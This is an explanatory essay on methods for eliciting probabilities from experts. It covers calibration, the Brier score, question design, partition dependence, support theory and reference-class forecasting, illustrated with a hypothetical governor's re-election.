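# Eliciting probabilities from experts: methods, calibration and comparison with chance devices

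## What an elicited probability is

Probability elicitation means asking a person how likely an event is and recording the answer as a number from 0 to 1, called an elicited probability. Analysts use it when they have no long record of repetitions to count from, as with the result of an election, the sales of a new product or the reliability of a machine that nobody has built.

In a hypothetical race, Governor Rivera is seeking re-election, and an expert on the state's politics, when asked, gives the governor a 65% chance of winning. Someone who draws a ball without looking from an urn of 65 red and 35 black balls also has a 65% chance of drawing red.

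A 65% chance of drawing a red ball from an urn and an expert's 65% probability for an election result use the same scale, and a person offered the same prize on either would seem to have no reason to prefer one. But anyone can count the balls in the urn, and two people who count carefully will agree. They can also draw many times, putting the ball back each time, and red will come up about 65% of the time. Nobody can rerun the election to check the expert's figure in this way. A second expert may say 55% without having miscounted anything, and the first may change to 58% a few days later. Whether these differences should change how people use the number depends partly on what "probability" means in each statement.

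### Belief, frequency and chance

A degree of belief is how confident a particular person is, at a particular time, that something is true. Staël von Holstein and Matheson, of the Decision Analysis Group at SRI International, based their methods on this meaning. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) calls probability "an encoding of information", so two people who know different things can properly give different probabilities for the same event. It defines information as whatever causes a person to change a probability. By this definition, a new poll that leaves an expert's probability at 65% contained no information for that expert.

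A long-run frequency is the share of repeated trials on which something happens, but a particular election happens only once. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) includes the 2020 presidential election among its examples of unrepeatable events. Richard von Mises held that probabilities are frequencies in idealised infinite sequences, and he accepted that the "probability of death" of one individual therefore has no meaning at all. By that standard, the expert has not stated a probability for Rivera unless the 65% refers to some larger class of governors.

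Physical chance is a property of a process in the world, such as the draw from the urn or the decay of a radium atom, and does not depend on what anyone believes about it.

Frequency, chance and degree of belief can take different values for the same event. Suppose someone draws from the urn ten times, replacing the ball each time, and gets eight reds. The frequency so far is 0.8, but the chance of red on each draw is still 0.65. A newcomer who knows only that the balls are red or black might have a degree of belief of 0.5 that the next ball will be red. If the newcomer then counts the balls, that belief ought to move to 0.65. The philosopher David Lewis made this a general rule, the Principal Principle, under which a person who knows the chance of an event, and nothing else that bears on the result, should have a degree of belief equal to that chance.

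No one can inspect the Rivera race in this way, and philosophers disagree about whether it has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. Lewis thought that intermediate chances were incompatible with determinism, while Barry Loewer has argued that some kinds of chance could exist in a deterministic world. The expert does not have to settle this before answering, because the 65% is a report of the expert's confidence whether or not the race has such a chance.

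Whatever a probability measures, the same arithmetic normally applies to it. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, something certain has probability 1, and the probabilities of two events that cannot both happen add up to the probability that one or the other happens. Rivera cannot both win and not win, and must do one of them, so

P(Rivera wins) + P(Rivera does not win) = 1.

An expert who gives Rivera a 65% chance of winning is committed to a 35% chance that Rivera does not win. A standard argument for this requirement uses bets. Suppose the expert instead says 65% and 45%, and so will pay 65 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Rivera wins and 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Rivera does not. The expert would then pay $1.10 for two tickets that together return exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,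 a person is open to a Dutch book if and only if their betting prices break the rules of probability.

This is a weak test, though, because an expert passes it whether they give Rivera 65% and 35% or 5% and 95%. Probability theory constrains the relations among the probabilities of uncertain events but does not determine the probabilities themselves (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983).

### A scale made of agreed examples

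Shafer and Tversky (1985), in *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, treat the choice of one probability over another, such as 0.65 over 0.55, as a problem of measurement. They compare the mind weighing evidence to a pan balance, which needs a set of standard weights. A numerical scale of probability similarly needs examples for which everyone already agrees on the number, and games of chance supply them. For instance, everyone who knows that 65% of the balls in an urn are red agrees that the probability of drawing a red one is 0.65. A person judges the probability of something else by comparing the evidence with a range of such urns and picking the one that matches best.

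They define P(A) = p as the judgment that the evidence supports A about as strongly as it would if one knew that a chance process was generating the truth and that the process produced A exactly p of the time. The expert on Rivera uses the urn to measure the strength of the evidence, and need not think that the election is like a draw from an urn in other respects or that chance will decide it.

Shafer and Tversky describe several ways to make the comparison. The expert could ask how often governors in Rivera's position win. The expert could also build a causal story about the economy, turnout and the challenger's money, and ask how strongly it tends towards a Rivera victory. Or the expert could ask at what odds a bet on Rivera would feel like a fair bet in a game of chance. Shafer and Tversky treat these methods as aids, each better suited to some kinds of evidence than others, and do not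 think that any one of them reveals the true meaning of probability.

They do rank them, however, and put betting last. One can ask about a bet whatever the evidence looks like, so the question does little to direct attention to the evidence. Gamblers back a team because they believe it will win, and do not usually discover that belief by looking at the bet. In *Weighing Evidence* (1983), an earlier version of the work, Shafer and Tversky add that questions about betting divert their own minds to side issues, such as how it would feel to lose and how much the other bettor knows.

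In the earlier version, Shafer and Tversky also write that people bring some beliefs to the task, and that the work of judging gives those beliefs a structure they did not have before. They reject the idea that people already have well-structured beliefs "hidden in their psyche" that only need to be drawn out. They would therefore rather talk of constructing probabilities than of eliciting them.

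In one of their examples, a spectator at a college swimming meet watches Curt Langley lead a 1,650-yard race. After 1,000 yards he is about half a minute ahead of his usual pace and seven seconds ahead of his nearest rival. To judge whether he will win, she considers what would happen if he kept up the pace, slowed down soon, or collapsed near the end. Later she assigns these possibilities probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, estimates his chance of winning under each, and arrives at an overall probability of 0.87. The example comes from real experience, and her reasoning at the poolside had been purely qualitative. She knew about swimming and about Langley, but it is hard to see in what sense she had a belief of 0.87.

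In the SRI manual, by contrast, Staël von Holstein and Matheson define a bias as a discrepancy between a person's response and an accurate description of that person's "underlying knowledge", which suggests that the response has something definite to match. Yet in their sample interview, a close simulation of a real one with disguised numbers, the expert seems to construct his judgment as he answers. The interviewer asks a marketing man for a really high figure for yearly sales of a new machine, and he says 2,000. He turns out to have been thinking only of the accounting market. Asked to include other uses, he says about 3,000, and eventually gives a one in ten chance that sales will exceed that.

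The two pictures are easier to reconcile than they seem. The marketing man knew things about the market before anyone asked, and a response can misrepresent what he knew, but he doesn't seem to have already worked out a number. If this is usual, two sensible ways of questioning the same expert on the same afternoon may produce 60% and 68% for Rivera, and there may be no fact about which one the expert really believed.

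### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Outcomes offer another kind of check, but a single outcome provides very little evidence, since 65% allows for Rivera to win or lose. Many forecasts together provide a better check, and Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, distinguish two qualities that a good record should have.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an expert gave the incumbent a 65% chance in each of twenty races and thirteen incumbents won, the expert was well calibrated at that value, because thirteen is 65% of twenty. If only eight had won, the expert would have been overconfident.

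Discrimination, which Smith and von Winterfeldt call resolution, is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. The expert who said 65% twenty times has shown none. Suppose a colleague looked at the same races and gave 90% to ten incumbents, nine of whom won, and 40% to the other ten, four of whom won. The colleague is just as well calibrated but has given the listener far more information about which incumbents were likely to win.

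Glenn Brier, of the United States Weather Bureau, proposed the score that most people now use to grade such forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about forecasters who studied the grading system harder than the weather and then announced something other than what they expected. For a single forecast of a single event, the Brier score is

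(r − x)²,

where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A report of 0.65 for Rivera scores 0.1225 if the governor wins and 0.4225 if the governor loses. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for both results, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these figures.) Over the twenty earlier races the expert averages 0.2275 and the more discriminating colleague 0.165.

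To see why the score favours honesty, let p be what the expert really believes and r what the expert reports. By the expert's own lights, the expected score is

E = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain r, so the expert's report does not affect it. The squared term is never negative and is zero only when r = p, so the honest report has the lowest expected score. An expert who believes the probability is 0.65 and reports it has an expected score of 0.2275. Reporting 0.9 raises that to 0.29, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.35.

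Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between r and x instead of its square, the same expert would expect a penalty of 0.455 from an honest report but only 0.35 from claiming certainty.

The p in the proof is the expert's own belief, so even a badly informed expert minimises the expected score by being honest. The proof also assumes that the expert cares only about the score. In Staël von Holstein and Matheson's sample interview, a marketing man boasts that as a salesman he beat his estimates by 400% year after year. His employer admired people who beat their estimates, so he had learned to estimate low.

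In Brier's series of 85 rain forecasts, rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones to some extent. But when they gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier advised that they adjust their scale.

All such checks depend on deciding which occasions belong together in a series, and Shafer and Tversky point out that this choice is itself part of the judgement. The series is fairly obvious for daily rain, but for Rivera it could be governors, incumbents of every kind, or everything the expert has ever forecast.

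### From bets to interviews

The idea of measuring belief is older than Brier's score and grew out of betting. In a 1926 essay, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out to derive degrees of belief from a person's preferences. Suppose someone with no stake in the race is indifferent between a certain prize and a gamble that gives a better prize if Rivera wins and a worse one otherwise. If the person values the certain prize at 65% of the way from the worse prize to the better one, their degree of belief in a Rivera victory is 0.65. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability more directly, as the price of a bet. Someone who would trade $100 payable on a Rivera victory for a sure $65, and would just as readily make the reverse trade, has a probability of 0.65.

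Betting prices in money are only a rough measure of a person's probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, some people enjoy gambling for its own sake, and some name different prices for buying and selling the same bet. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the theory its classic form. Savage used axioms about consistent preferences to derive both a person's probabilities and the values the person puts on outcomes.

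None of this explained how to get a probability from an expert, a problem that decision analysts took up. According to Smith and von Winterfeldt, Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and John Pratt at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford turned Savage's theory into a method for practical decisions during the 1960s, and Ronald Howard named the field "decision analysis" in 1966. He and James Matheson then founded the group at the Stanford Research Institute, which sold such analyses to clients and needed probabilities from the clients' experts.

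Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein published the group's procedure in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975), and the manual followed three years later. The procedure is an interview that typically lasts 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of cases the preparation takes longer than getting the numbers. Near the end, the interviewer checks the answers against a chance device. For instance, the interviewer may set the coloured part of a wheel to 65% and ask whether the expert would rather bet on the wheel landing on that colour or on the event happening. Psychologists have learned much more about errors of judgement since then, but Smith and von Winterfeldt reported in 2004 that the protocol and its variants were still widely used.

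## Writing the question and choosing the experts

If two experts are asked "Will Governor Rivera be re-elected?" and one says 65% and the other 55%, they may agree about the race and differ only over what counts as being re-elected. Getting a useful probability therefore starts with wording the question and choosing who will answer it, before anyone uses a probability wheel.

### The clairvoyance test

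Staël von Holstein and Matheson test a question by imagining a clairvoyant, someone who can see the future but has to answer without asking what the questioner meant. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails. The clairvoyant would need to know the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether the questioner wants the buying or the selling price. They offer instead the closing price of 10,000 bushels on June 30, 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. (Even this leaves out the kind of wheat, unless the exchange's rules settle it.)

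The question about Rivera fails too. Rivera might lead by 300 votes on election night and lose a recount three weeks later. Rivera might withdraw in August. A television network might call the race for one candidate and the state might certify the other. A repaired version could read:

*Will the state board of elections certify Governor Rivera, on or before December 31, 2028, as the winner of the election for governor scheduled for November 7, 2028? After a recount, the board's latest certificate on or before December 31 counts. If Rivera withdraws or dies before the vote, or if the board has certified nobody by the deadline, the answer is no.*

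The clause about withdrawal also changes the answer. Suppose the expert gives Rivera a 4% chance of dropping out and a 65% chance of winning otherwise. The repaired question counts withdrawal as a loss, so its probability is 0.96 × 0.65, or about 62%. A client who only wants to know how Rivera would do with the voters might prefer to cancel the question if Rivera withdraws, which makes the answer 65%. Either version passes the clairvoyance test, but a question that doesn't say how to treat withdrawal fails it, so someone has to choose.

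Staël von Holstein and Matheson also advise breaking up a question when the expert keeps answering "it depends". Perhaps Rivera's chances depend on whether a popular former senator enters the race. The expert might give Rivera 70% if the senator stays out and 45% if the senator runs, with a 20% chance of the senator running. The combined figure is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.65.

An expert who answers the single question has to do this sum in their head, and the manual advises that "mental acrobatics should be minimized".

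Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, a review of how analysts run expert elicitations, recommend that the team include at least one specialist in the field who helps write the questions but does not answer them. They pass on advice that 20 questions is a reasonable number for one day, but know of no study that has measured how the number of questions affects the quality of the answers.

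### Unstated assumptions and the length of the period

Even when a question passes the clairvoyance test, experts may answer a narrower one. According to the SRI manual, people often leave out wars, major strikes and price controls because they do not think predicting them is their job. When such an event pushes the result outside their range, they are less surprised than they should be and attribute it to a drastic change that was not their responsibility. The marketing man who had been thinking only of the accounting market made a milder version of the same mistake.

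The manual's remedy is to have the expert look back from an imagined future. An interviewer might say that it is January 2029 and Rivera has lost by twelve points, then ask what happened. If the expert cites an indictment, they probably assumed there would be none when they gave the 65%. The interviewer can then write that condition into the question, or ask someone who knows about the investigation how likely an indictment is.

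The length of the period is also easy to neglect. Staël von Holstein and Matheson report that people may give similar probabilities to a major war in the Middle East whether the question covers the next month or the next year. They offer this as an observation from practice and cite no experiment for it, so it is hard to say how common or how large the error is. It is easy to see why it would be an error, though. If an event has the same chance p in every month, independently of the other months, its chance of happening at least once in a year is

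1 − (1 − p)¹².

An event with a 5% chance of happening each month has a 46% chance of happening within a year. An expert who gives a 5% chance that Rivera will resign within a month, and the same chance within a year, therefore needs a reason for the two answers being equal. There could be a good one, for instance if the only threat to Rivera is a court ruling due next week. The manual suggests asking about periods of several lengths and discussing the answers with the expert if they barely change.

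### Partition dependence

For many questions, the expert divides 100% among a list of possible outcomes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities drift towards equal shares for the listed outcomes, so their answers depend on how the possibilities are divided up. They call this partition dependence. Their explanation is that people start by giving every outcome the same probability and then do not adjust enough for what they know.

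In an experiment reported in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, a group of researchers and practitioners, to assign probabilities to five ranges for the society's size in five years. For half of the members, four ranges covered sizes up to 1,000 and one covered everything above that. The other half saw one range for sizes up to 1,000 and four above it. The median probability of the society having more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

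Knowledge of the subject reduces the effect. Fox and Clemen also asked MBA students, who had some training in probability, where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. For each index, some students saw "4,000 or below" as one of four ranges, while others saw it split into three of the four. The students rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at a median of 0 out of 10, and their median probabilities for "4,000 or below" were 25% and 75%, exactly what they would get by dividing probability equally among the ranges. For the NASDAQ, which they knew better (a median rating of 7), the medians were 25% and 50%, still a big difference when only the layout of the form had changed.

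A simple formula gives a feel for the size of the problem. Let b be the probability that the expert's evidence alone would support, n the number of outcomes on the list, k the number of those outcomes that make up the event, and w the weight on equal shares. Then

stated probability = (1 − w)b + w(k/n).

*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) uses a fuller model of this kind for online and workbook questionnaires, with extra terms for the effect of a person's earlier answers. Applied to Fox and Clemen's medians, the simple version gives a weight of 0.25 for the decision analysts, 0.5 for the students judging the NASDAQ and 1 for the students judging Jakarta. These weights are rough because they come from comparing the medians of different groups of people.

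If an expert's evidence supports a 65% chance that Rivera wins, and the expert gives that evidence the same weight as the decision analysts did, the answer will still depend on the list of options. With the same knowledge each time, the expert would put Rivera's chance of winning at about 61% if the only options were "Rivera wins" and "Rivera does not win", 55% if the options were Rivera and three named challengers, and 67.5% if they were three sizes of Rivera victory and a single entry for defeat.

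A question's wording can affect which possibilities people consider, even if it doesn't list them. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich in which students judged how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week. The median answer was 30%. When the question was whether the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The first wording can lead people to think of two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, while the second can lead them to think of seven days.

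Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several of these tests with 603 Americans online. The weather question again produced a difference, but a smaller one, with medians of about 24% and 15%. A question about whether a job applicant would receive an offer gave 70% and 50%. They found no reliable difference for a question about which of 30 stocks would rise most. The wording also did not affect how many people turned down a sure $10 for a chance of $50 on one of those stocks. In the original experiment, 23% had taken the bet under one wording and 11% under the other, but the original researchers paid some participants according to their choices, and Ding and Feldman did not. The wording of a question can therefore change the probability people state, but the evidence that it changes what they would do is much weaker.

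Asking for a range instead of a single number does not remove the effect. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that untrained people's lower and upper probabilities also depend on the partition. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, suggest working in stages, so the expert on Rivera would first judge how likely the governor is to win, then divide the remaining probability among the challengers. They also suggest asking how many times more likely one outcome is than another, instead of having the expert distribute points.

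Neither idea produces a neutral list, though both seem sensible. With two options, the equal share is 50%, and the SRI manual warns that "fifty-fifty" is a tempting place to start. When the answer matters, an analyst can ask different experts the same question with different lists and see how much their probabilities differ.

### Support theory

Descriptions matter in another way. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as against B is

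P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s(A) is the support for A. The main claim is that a description tends to gain support when someone spells out the cases it contains, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking.

For example, suppose an expert gives 65 units of support to "Rivera wins" and 35 to "Rivera does not win". The expert's judged probability of a win is 65%. The interviewer then replaces "does not win" with "loses the primary, loses in November, withdraws, or dies before the vote". This describes the same event, but the expert had not been thinking about the primary, so the support for Rivera not winning rises to 50. The judged probability of a win falls to 65/115, or about 57%.

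Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University the case of a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack and assigned each physician at random to judge one of four outcomes. The average probabilities were:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
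| Survives the admission but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The patient can have only one of these outcomes, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Each physician saw a description of one outcome and had to imagine the alternatives, and apparently gave them too little weight. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that the outcome they were given was likely.

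Support theory also predicts that the excess will disappear when there are only two possibilities, because the same two amounts of support appear in both judgments. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, at 78% on average, and the other half judged the chance that he would die there, at 21% on average. The total of 99% is good evidence against the simpler idea that people inflate the probability of whatever they are asked about.

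However, it does not distinguish support theory from partition dependence. A physician who thinks of one outcome as either happening or not happening, and so shifts the estimate towards 50%, would produce much the same pattern. This shift pushes the sum of the probabilities above 100% when there are four outcomes, but cancels out when there are two.

Fox and Clemen found a case where they could separate the effect of reminding people of possibilities from the effect of asking for more judgments. They asked which business school would come top in the next *Business Week* ranking. The probability given to "a school other than Wharton" did not rise when it was described as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton", but it did rise when each of those schools had its own line and subjects gave a separate probability for each. The subjects already knew that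 Harvard has a business school, so the number of separate judgments made the difference. Reminders probably matter more where people would otherwise forget a possibility, as with a rare diagnosis or a governor's primary.

Details can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description listed only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also listed four others.

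More detail does not always bring people closer to the truth. In the heart attack study, every group of physicians gave a higher figure than the published frequency for the outcome they judged, so spelling out all four outcomes separately made the total worse. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For Rivera, this means that a question listing the ways to lose should describe the ways to win in as much detail.

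### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of artificial intelligence researchers show that the form of a question can affect the forecast. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some gave the year by which a milestone would have a set chance, such as 50%, of having happened. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. In this series of surveys, the second question has tended to produce later forecasts. Both answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so a person with a settled view should give consistent answers to the two questions.

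Changing the description of the milestone had a far larger effect. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but not until 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how automating them all could take another 69 years. AI has moved quickly since 2023 and the dates are of little use now, but the gap between them is a good reason to check exactly what a survey asked before quoting its median.

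### Whom to ask

Hanea and colleagues conclude from the research that looking for senior people and asking them who else is good does not work well as a way to find experts. They report no correlation between a person's credentials, or recommendations from their peers, and the quality of their judgments about uncertain facts. This casts doubt on choosing forecasters by their titles or citations. Knowledge may still matter, because the people in such studies have usually already passed some test of relevant knowledge. A lack of correlation among professors is little evidence of how professors compare with laypeople.

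Self-rated knowledge can help predict how much people will lean on equal shares. In the stock index experiment, the students did so less for the index they said they knew better. But this compares two indexes, so it doesn't show whether the most confident student was the most accurate. Instead of relying on self-ratings, some analysts test experts on calibration questions and give more weight to those who do well.

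Hanea and colleagues recommend choosing experts who differ in specialism, experience, age and gender, in the hope that they will think differently. For the question about Rivera, a group made up of a pollster, a local reporter, a political scientist and someone who has run campaigns in the state would probably know more than four pollsters who read the same surveys.

Simulations and experiments in one review suggest that five to twelve experts are enough for a fairly stable simple average. With fewer than five, one eccentric answer can change the average a lot, and beyond twelve, each extra expert adds very little. Current practical advice is to recruit four to ten, plus a few spares in case some drop out. Nobody seems to have found a formula for the best mix of experts, and the choice often depends on the budget.

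### Motives

A knowledgeable expert can still have reasons to give a misleading number. The marketing man who had learned to estimate low is one example. Staël von Holstein and Matheson also describe a project manager who gives a high estimate of a project's performance to keep its funding. An expert may also hide uncertainty because people in that position are expected to know what will happen. This last motive is easy to miss because the expert has nothing to gain from either outcome.

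Some of this distortion is unintentional. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that people often underestimate how long a software project will take, even when nobody is pressing them and they gain nothing from a short estimate. They class all biases of this kind as hard to correct. By contrast, people usually accept that they have broken a rule of probability once someone shows them the rule.

The SRI interview begins with an open discussion of what the expert might gain or lose from the answer. The interviewer also explains that a probability is not a promise, which may help someone whose employer treats forecasts as targets. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest using several experts with different points of view, offering hypothetical bets against the outcome the expert wants, and breaking the question into parts whose answers are harder to bias. Hanea and colleagues add that the people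 running the exercise should preferably have no stake in the decision.

Rivera's campaign manager may have the best private polling in the state, but also has every reason to say that the governor is winning. Asking the manager what the polling shows, and having someone else judge the probability, keeps most of the manager's knowledge while removing some of the bias. The manager can also affect the result, and Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise rewriting any question whose answer depends on the expert's own decisions.

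### A checklist for someone else's question

- Could a clairvoyant answer it without asking anything? Look for a date, a source that settles the result, and a rule for recounts, withdrawals and other awkward cases.
- What did the forecaster assume would not happen?
- How long is the period, and would the same person have given a different number for a period half as long?
- How many outcomes did the forecaster see, and who wrote the list? If there were five and the answer is 20%, the forecaster may have known very little.
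- Did the question spell out one side in more detail than the other?
- How many people answered, and did anyone choose them for a reason other than reputation?
- What would each of them gain from a high number, a low one, or one that sounded certain?

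## Estimating from comparable past cases

An expert who knows how often governors like Rivera win can start from that rate before considering Rivera in particular. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, give the example of a new restaurant, which someone may expect to succeed because it has a great location and a great chef, or because it belongs to a chain whose new branches nearly always succeed. The first reason is about this one restaurant, while the second relies on a set of past cases, which forecasters call a reference class.

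People often know how comparable past cases turned out but don't use that knowledge. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a small team on a decision-making course for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, who had a lot of experience with new curricula, to think of similar projects. The man said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was probably below average, and the project ended up taking eight years.

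Shafer and Tversky describe the man's second answer as an "outside view", based on how long similar projects took. An "inside view" tries to judge the forces that could delay this particular project. They also suggest that he first asked which projects finished, and only then how long they took, because it is easier to search one's memory thoroughly for a simple fact than for a date.

One project is weak evidence, but Green and Armstrong describe an experiment with a similar result. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take. Most were too optimistic, but those who had first thought about similar tasks were less so, and were twice as likely to finish before their predicted time.

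### From a count to a probability

The expert on Rivera should write down several possible classes before counting anything, because someone who counts first can keep whichever class gives the answer they wanted. Suppose the expert lists two: the last 20 races in Rivera's region in which a governor sought re-election, and 18 races elsewhere in the country in which the governor's approval rating was below 45% (Rivera's is 44%). Incumbents won 14 of the 20 regional races (70%) and 9 of the 18 races with low approval (50%).

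Small counts can give silly answers. If only three governors had run and all three had won, the share would be 100%, and nobody should be that sure about the fourth. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss:

estimate = (wins + 1) / (races + 2).

Three wins out of three become 80%. The regional count becomes 15/22, or 68%, and the low-approval count stays at 50%.

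The correction moved the regional figure by about two points, while switching from one class to the other moves the estimate by 18. There is no formula for choosing the class, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem. A narrower class contains governors who are more like Rivera, but fewer of them. The expert could look only at unpopular governors who faced a well-known challenger in a growing economy, but might find just three cases.

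The counts are too small even to show whether low approval matters. If it made no difference, two samples of this size would differ by 20 points or more about one time in five. The expert therefore has to rely partly on other knowledge, such as the fairly safe assumption that voters are less likely to vote for a governor they disapprove of.

How, then, could an expert defend 65%? One way is to argue that Rivera belongs mostly with the regional races, because 44% is barely below the cut-off and Rivera's approval has been rising. If the regional figure gets five-sixths of the weight, the estimate is

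(5/6) × 0.68 + (1/6) × 0.50 = 0.65.

A colleague could start from 50% and reach the same estimate. Suppose Rivera has a large fundraising lead, and the colleague thinks such leads are 1.86 times as common among unpopular governors who win as among those who lose. By Bayes's theorem, the colleague multiplies the starting odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. Even odds become 1.86 to 1, which is a probability of 1.86/2.86, or 65%. The colleague must not then subtract a few points for Rivera's low approval, because every governor in that class had low approval too.

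Ratios are convenient because the expert only has to say how much likelier a fundraising lead is for winners than for losers, not how likely it is overall. But they can overwhelm the starting figure. In *Weighing Evidence*, Shafer and Tversky work through an argument about whether three kinds of early human fossil from Kenya belong to one species, two or three. They first give a single species a probability of 75%. They then judge that the differences in anatomy would be 100 times less likely if all three kinds were one species than if they were three, and they apply another factor of 100 for where the fossils were found. This brings the probability of a single species below 0.1%. Shafer and Tversky ask whether someone who says "100 times" is judging that ratio or expressing how strong the argument feels. The same doubt applies to an adjustment that raises Rivera's probability from 68% to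 95%.

The last step is to write down the reasons. The expert's note might read:

*Region: 14 of 20, smoothed to 68%. Low approval elsewhere: 9 of 18, 50%. Weights 5 to 1, because approval is 44% and rising. Estimate 65% if Rivera stays in the race. If approval drops below 40%, weight the lists equally, which gives 59%.*

Someone who disagrees can now object to the weights or the cut-off as well as the conclusion. The note also helps readers see that the 65% leaves out the 4% chance that Rivera drops out, because both lists contain only governors who were still on the ballot in November. If withdrawal counts as a loss, the answer is still about 62%.

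### Structured analogies

Sometimes nobody has compiled a list of past cases to count, as with disputes in which one country threatens to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong devised a procedure called structured analogies for such situations.

An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes, and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert describes as many similar cases as they can and notes how each resembles and differs from the situation. The expert then rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10 and matches its result to one of the listed outcomes. The administrator, not the expert, turns these answers into a forecast by a fixed rule. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, the rule was to forecast the outcome of the case the expert had rated most similar.

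For example, one expert read about a hostile bid for a telephone company and recalled a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The outcome of the bank takeover, the highest-rated case, matched "succeeded at, or close to" the offer price, so that outcome became the forecast.

Green and Armstrong suspect that people left to themselves find one analogy that supports their view and then stop looking. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials chose Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site and looked no further. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude. One spill doesn't prove that the approval was wrong, but the officials had based their confidence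 on a single site with a short history.

To test the procedure, Green and Armstrong sent experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a sit-in by artists and the quarrel over the dam. Most of the conflicts were disguised, and each had three to six possible outcomes. The figures below are averages across the eight.

| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
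| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Expert recalled one case | 38% |
| Expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

If the two methods were equally good, a gain as large as that from 32% to 46% would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is encouraging, but most of the gain comes from the dam dispute (92% against 50%) and a pay dispute in professional sport (57% against 18%). Across the other six conflicts the gain averages about five percentage points, and unaided experts did better on the nurses' dispute. The 60% figure is based on only 23 forecasts.

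The comparison was not randomised either. When experts asked for analogies could not think of any, Green and Armstrong counted their forecasts as unaided. These made up nearly a third of the forecasts from experts asked for analogies. They were slightly more accurate than the other unaided forecasts, so moving them did not make unaided judgment look worse. But the 46% comes only from experts who could recall something relevant, and they may have understood the conflicts better to begin with.

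Forecasts seem to have been more accurate when the administrator, rather than the experts, derived them from the experts' analogies. Experts who made their own predictions after listing their cases were right 42% of the time. In 22 forecasts they went against their own analogies, and only 25% of those were correct, compared with 45% when the administrator applied the rule to the same answers. Working with other people took longer and made no difference to accuracy.

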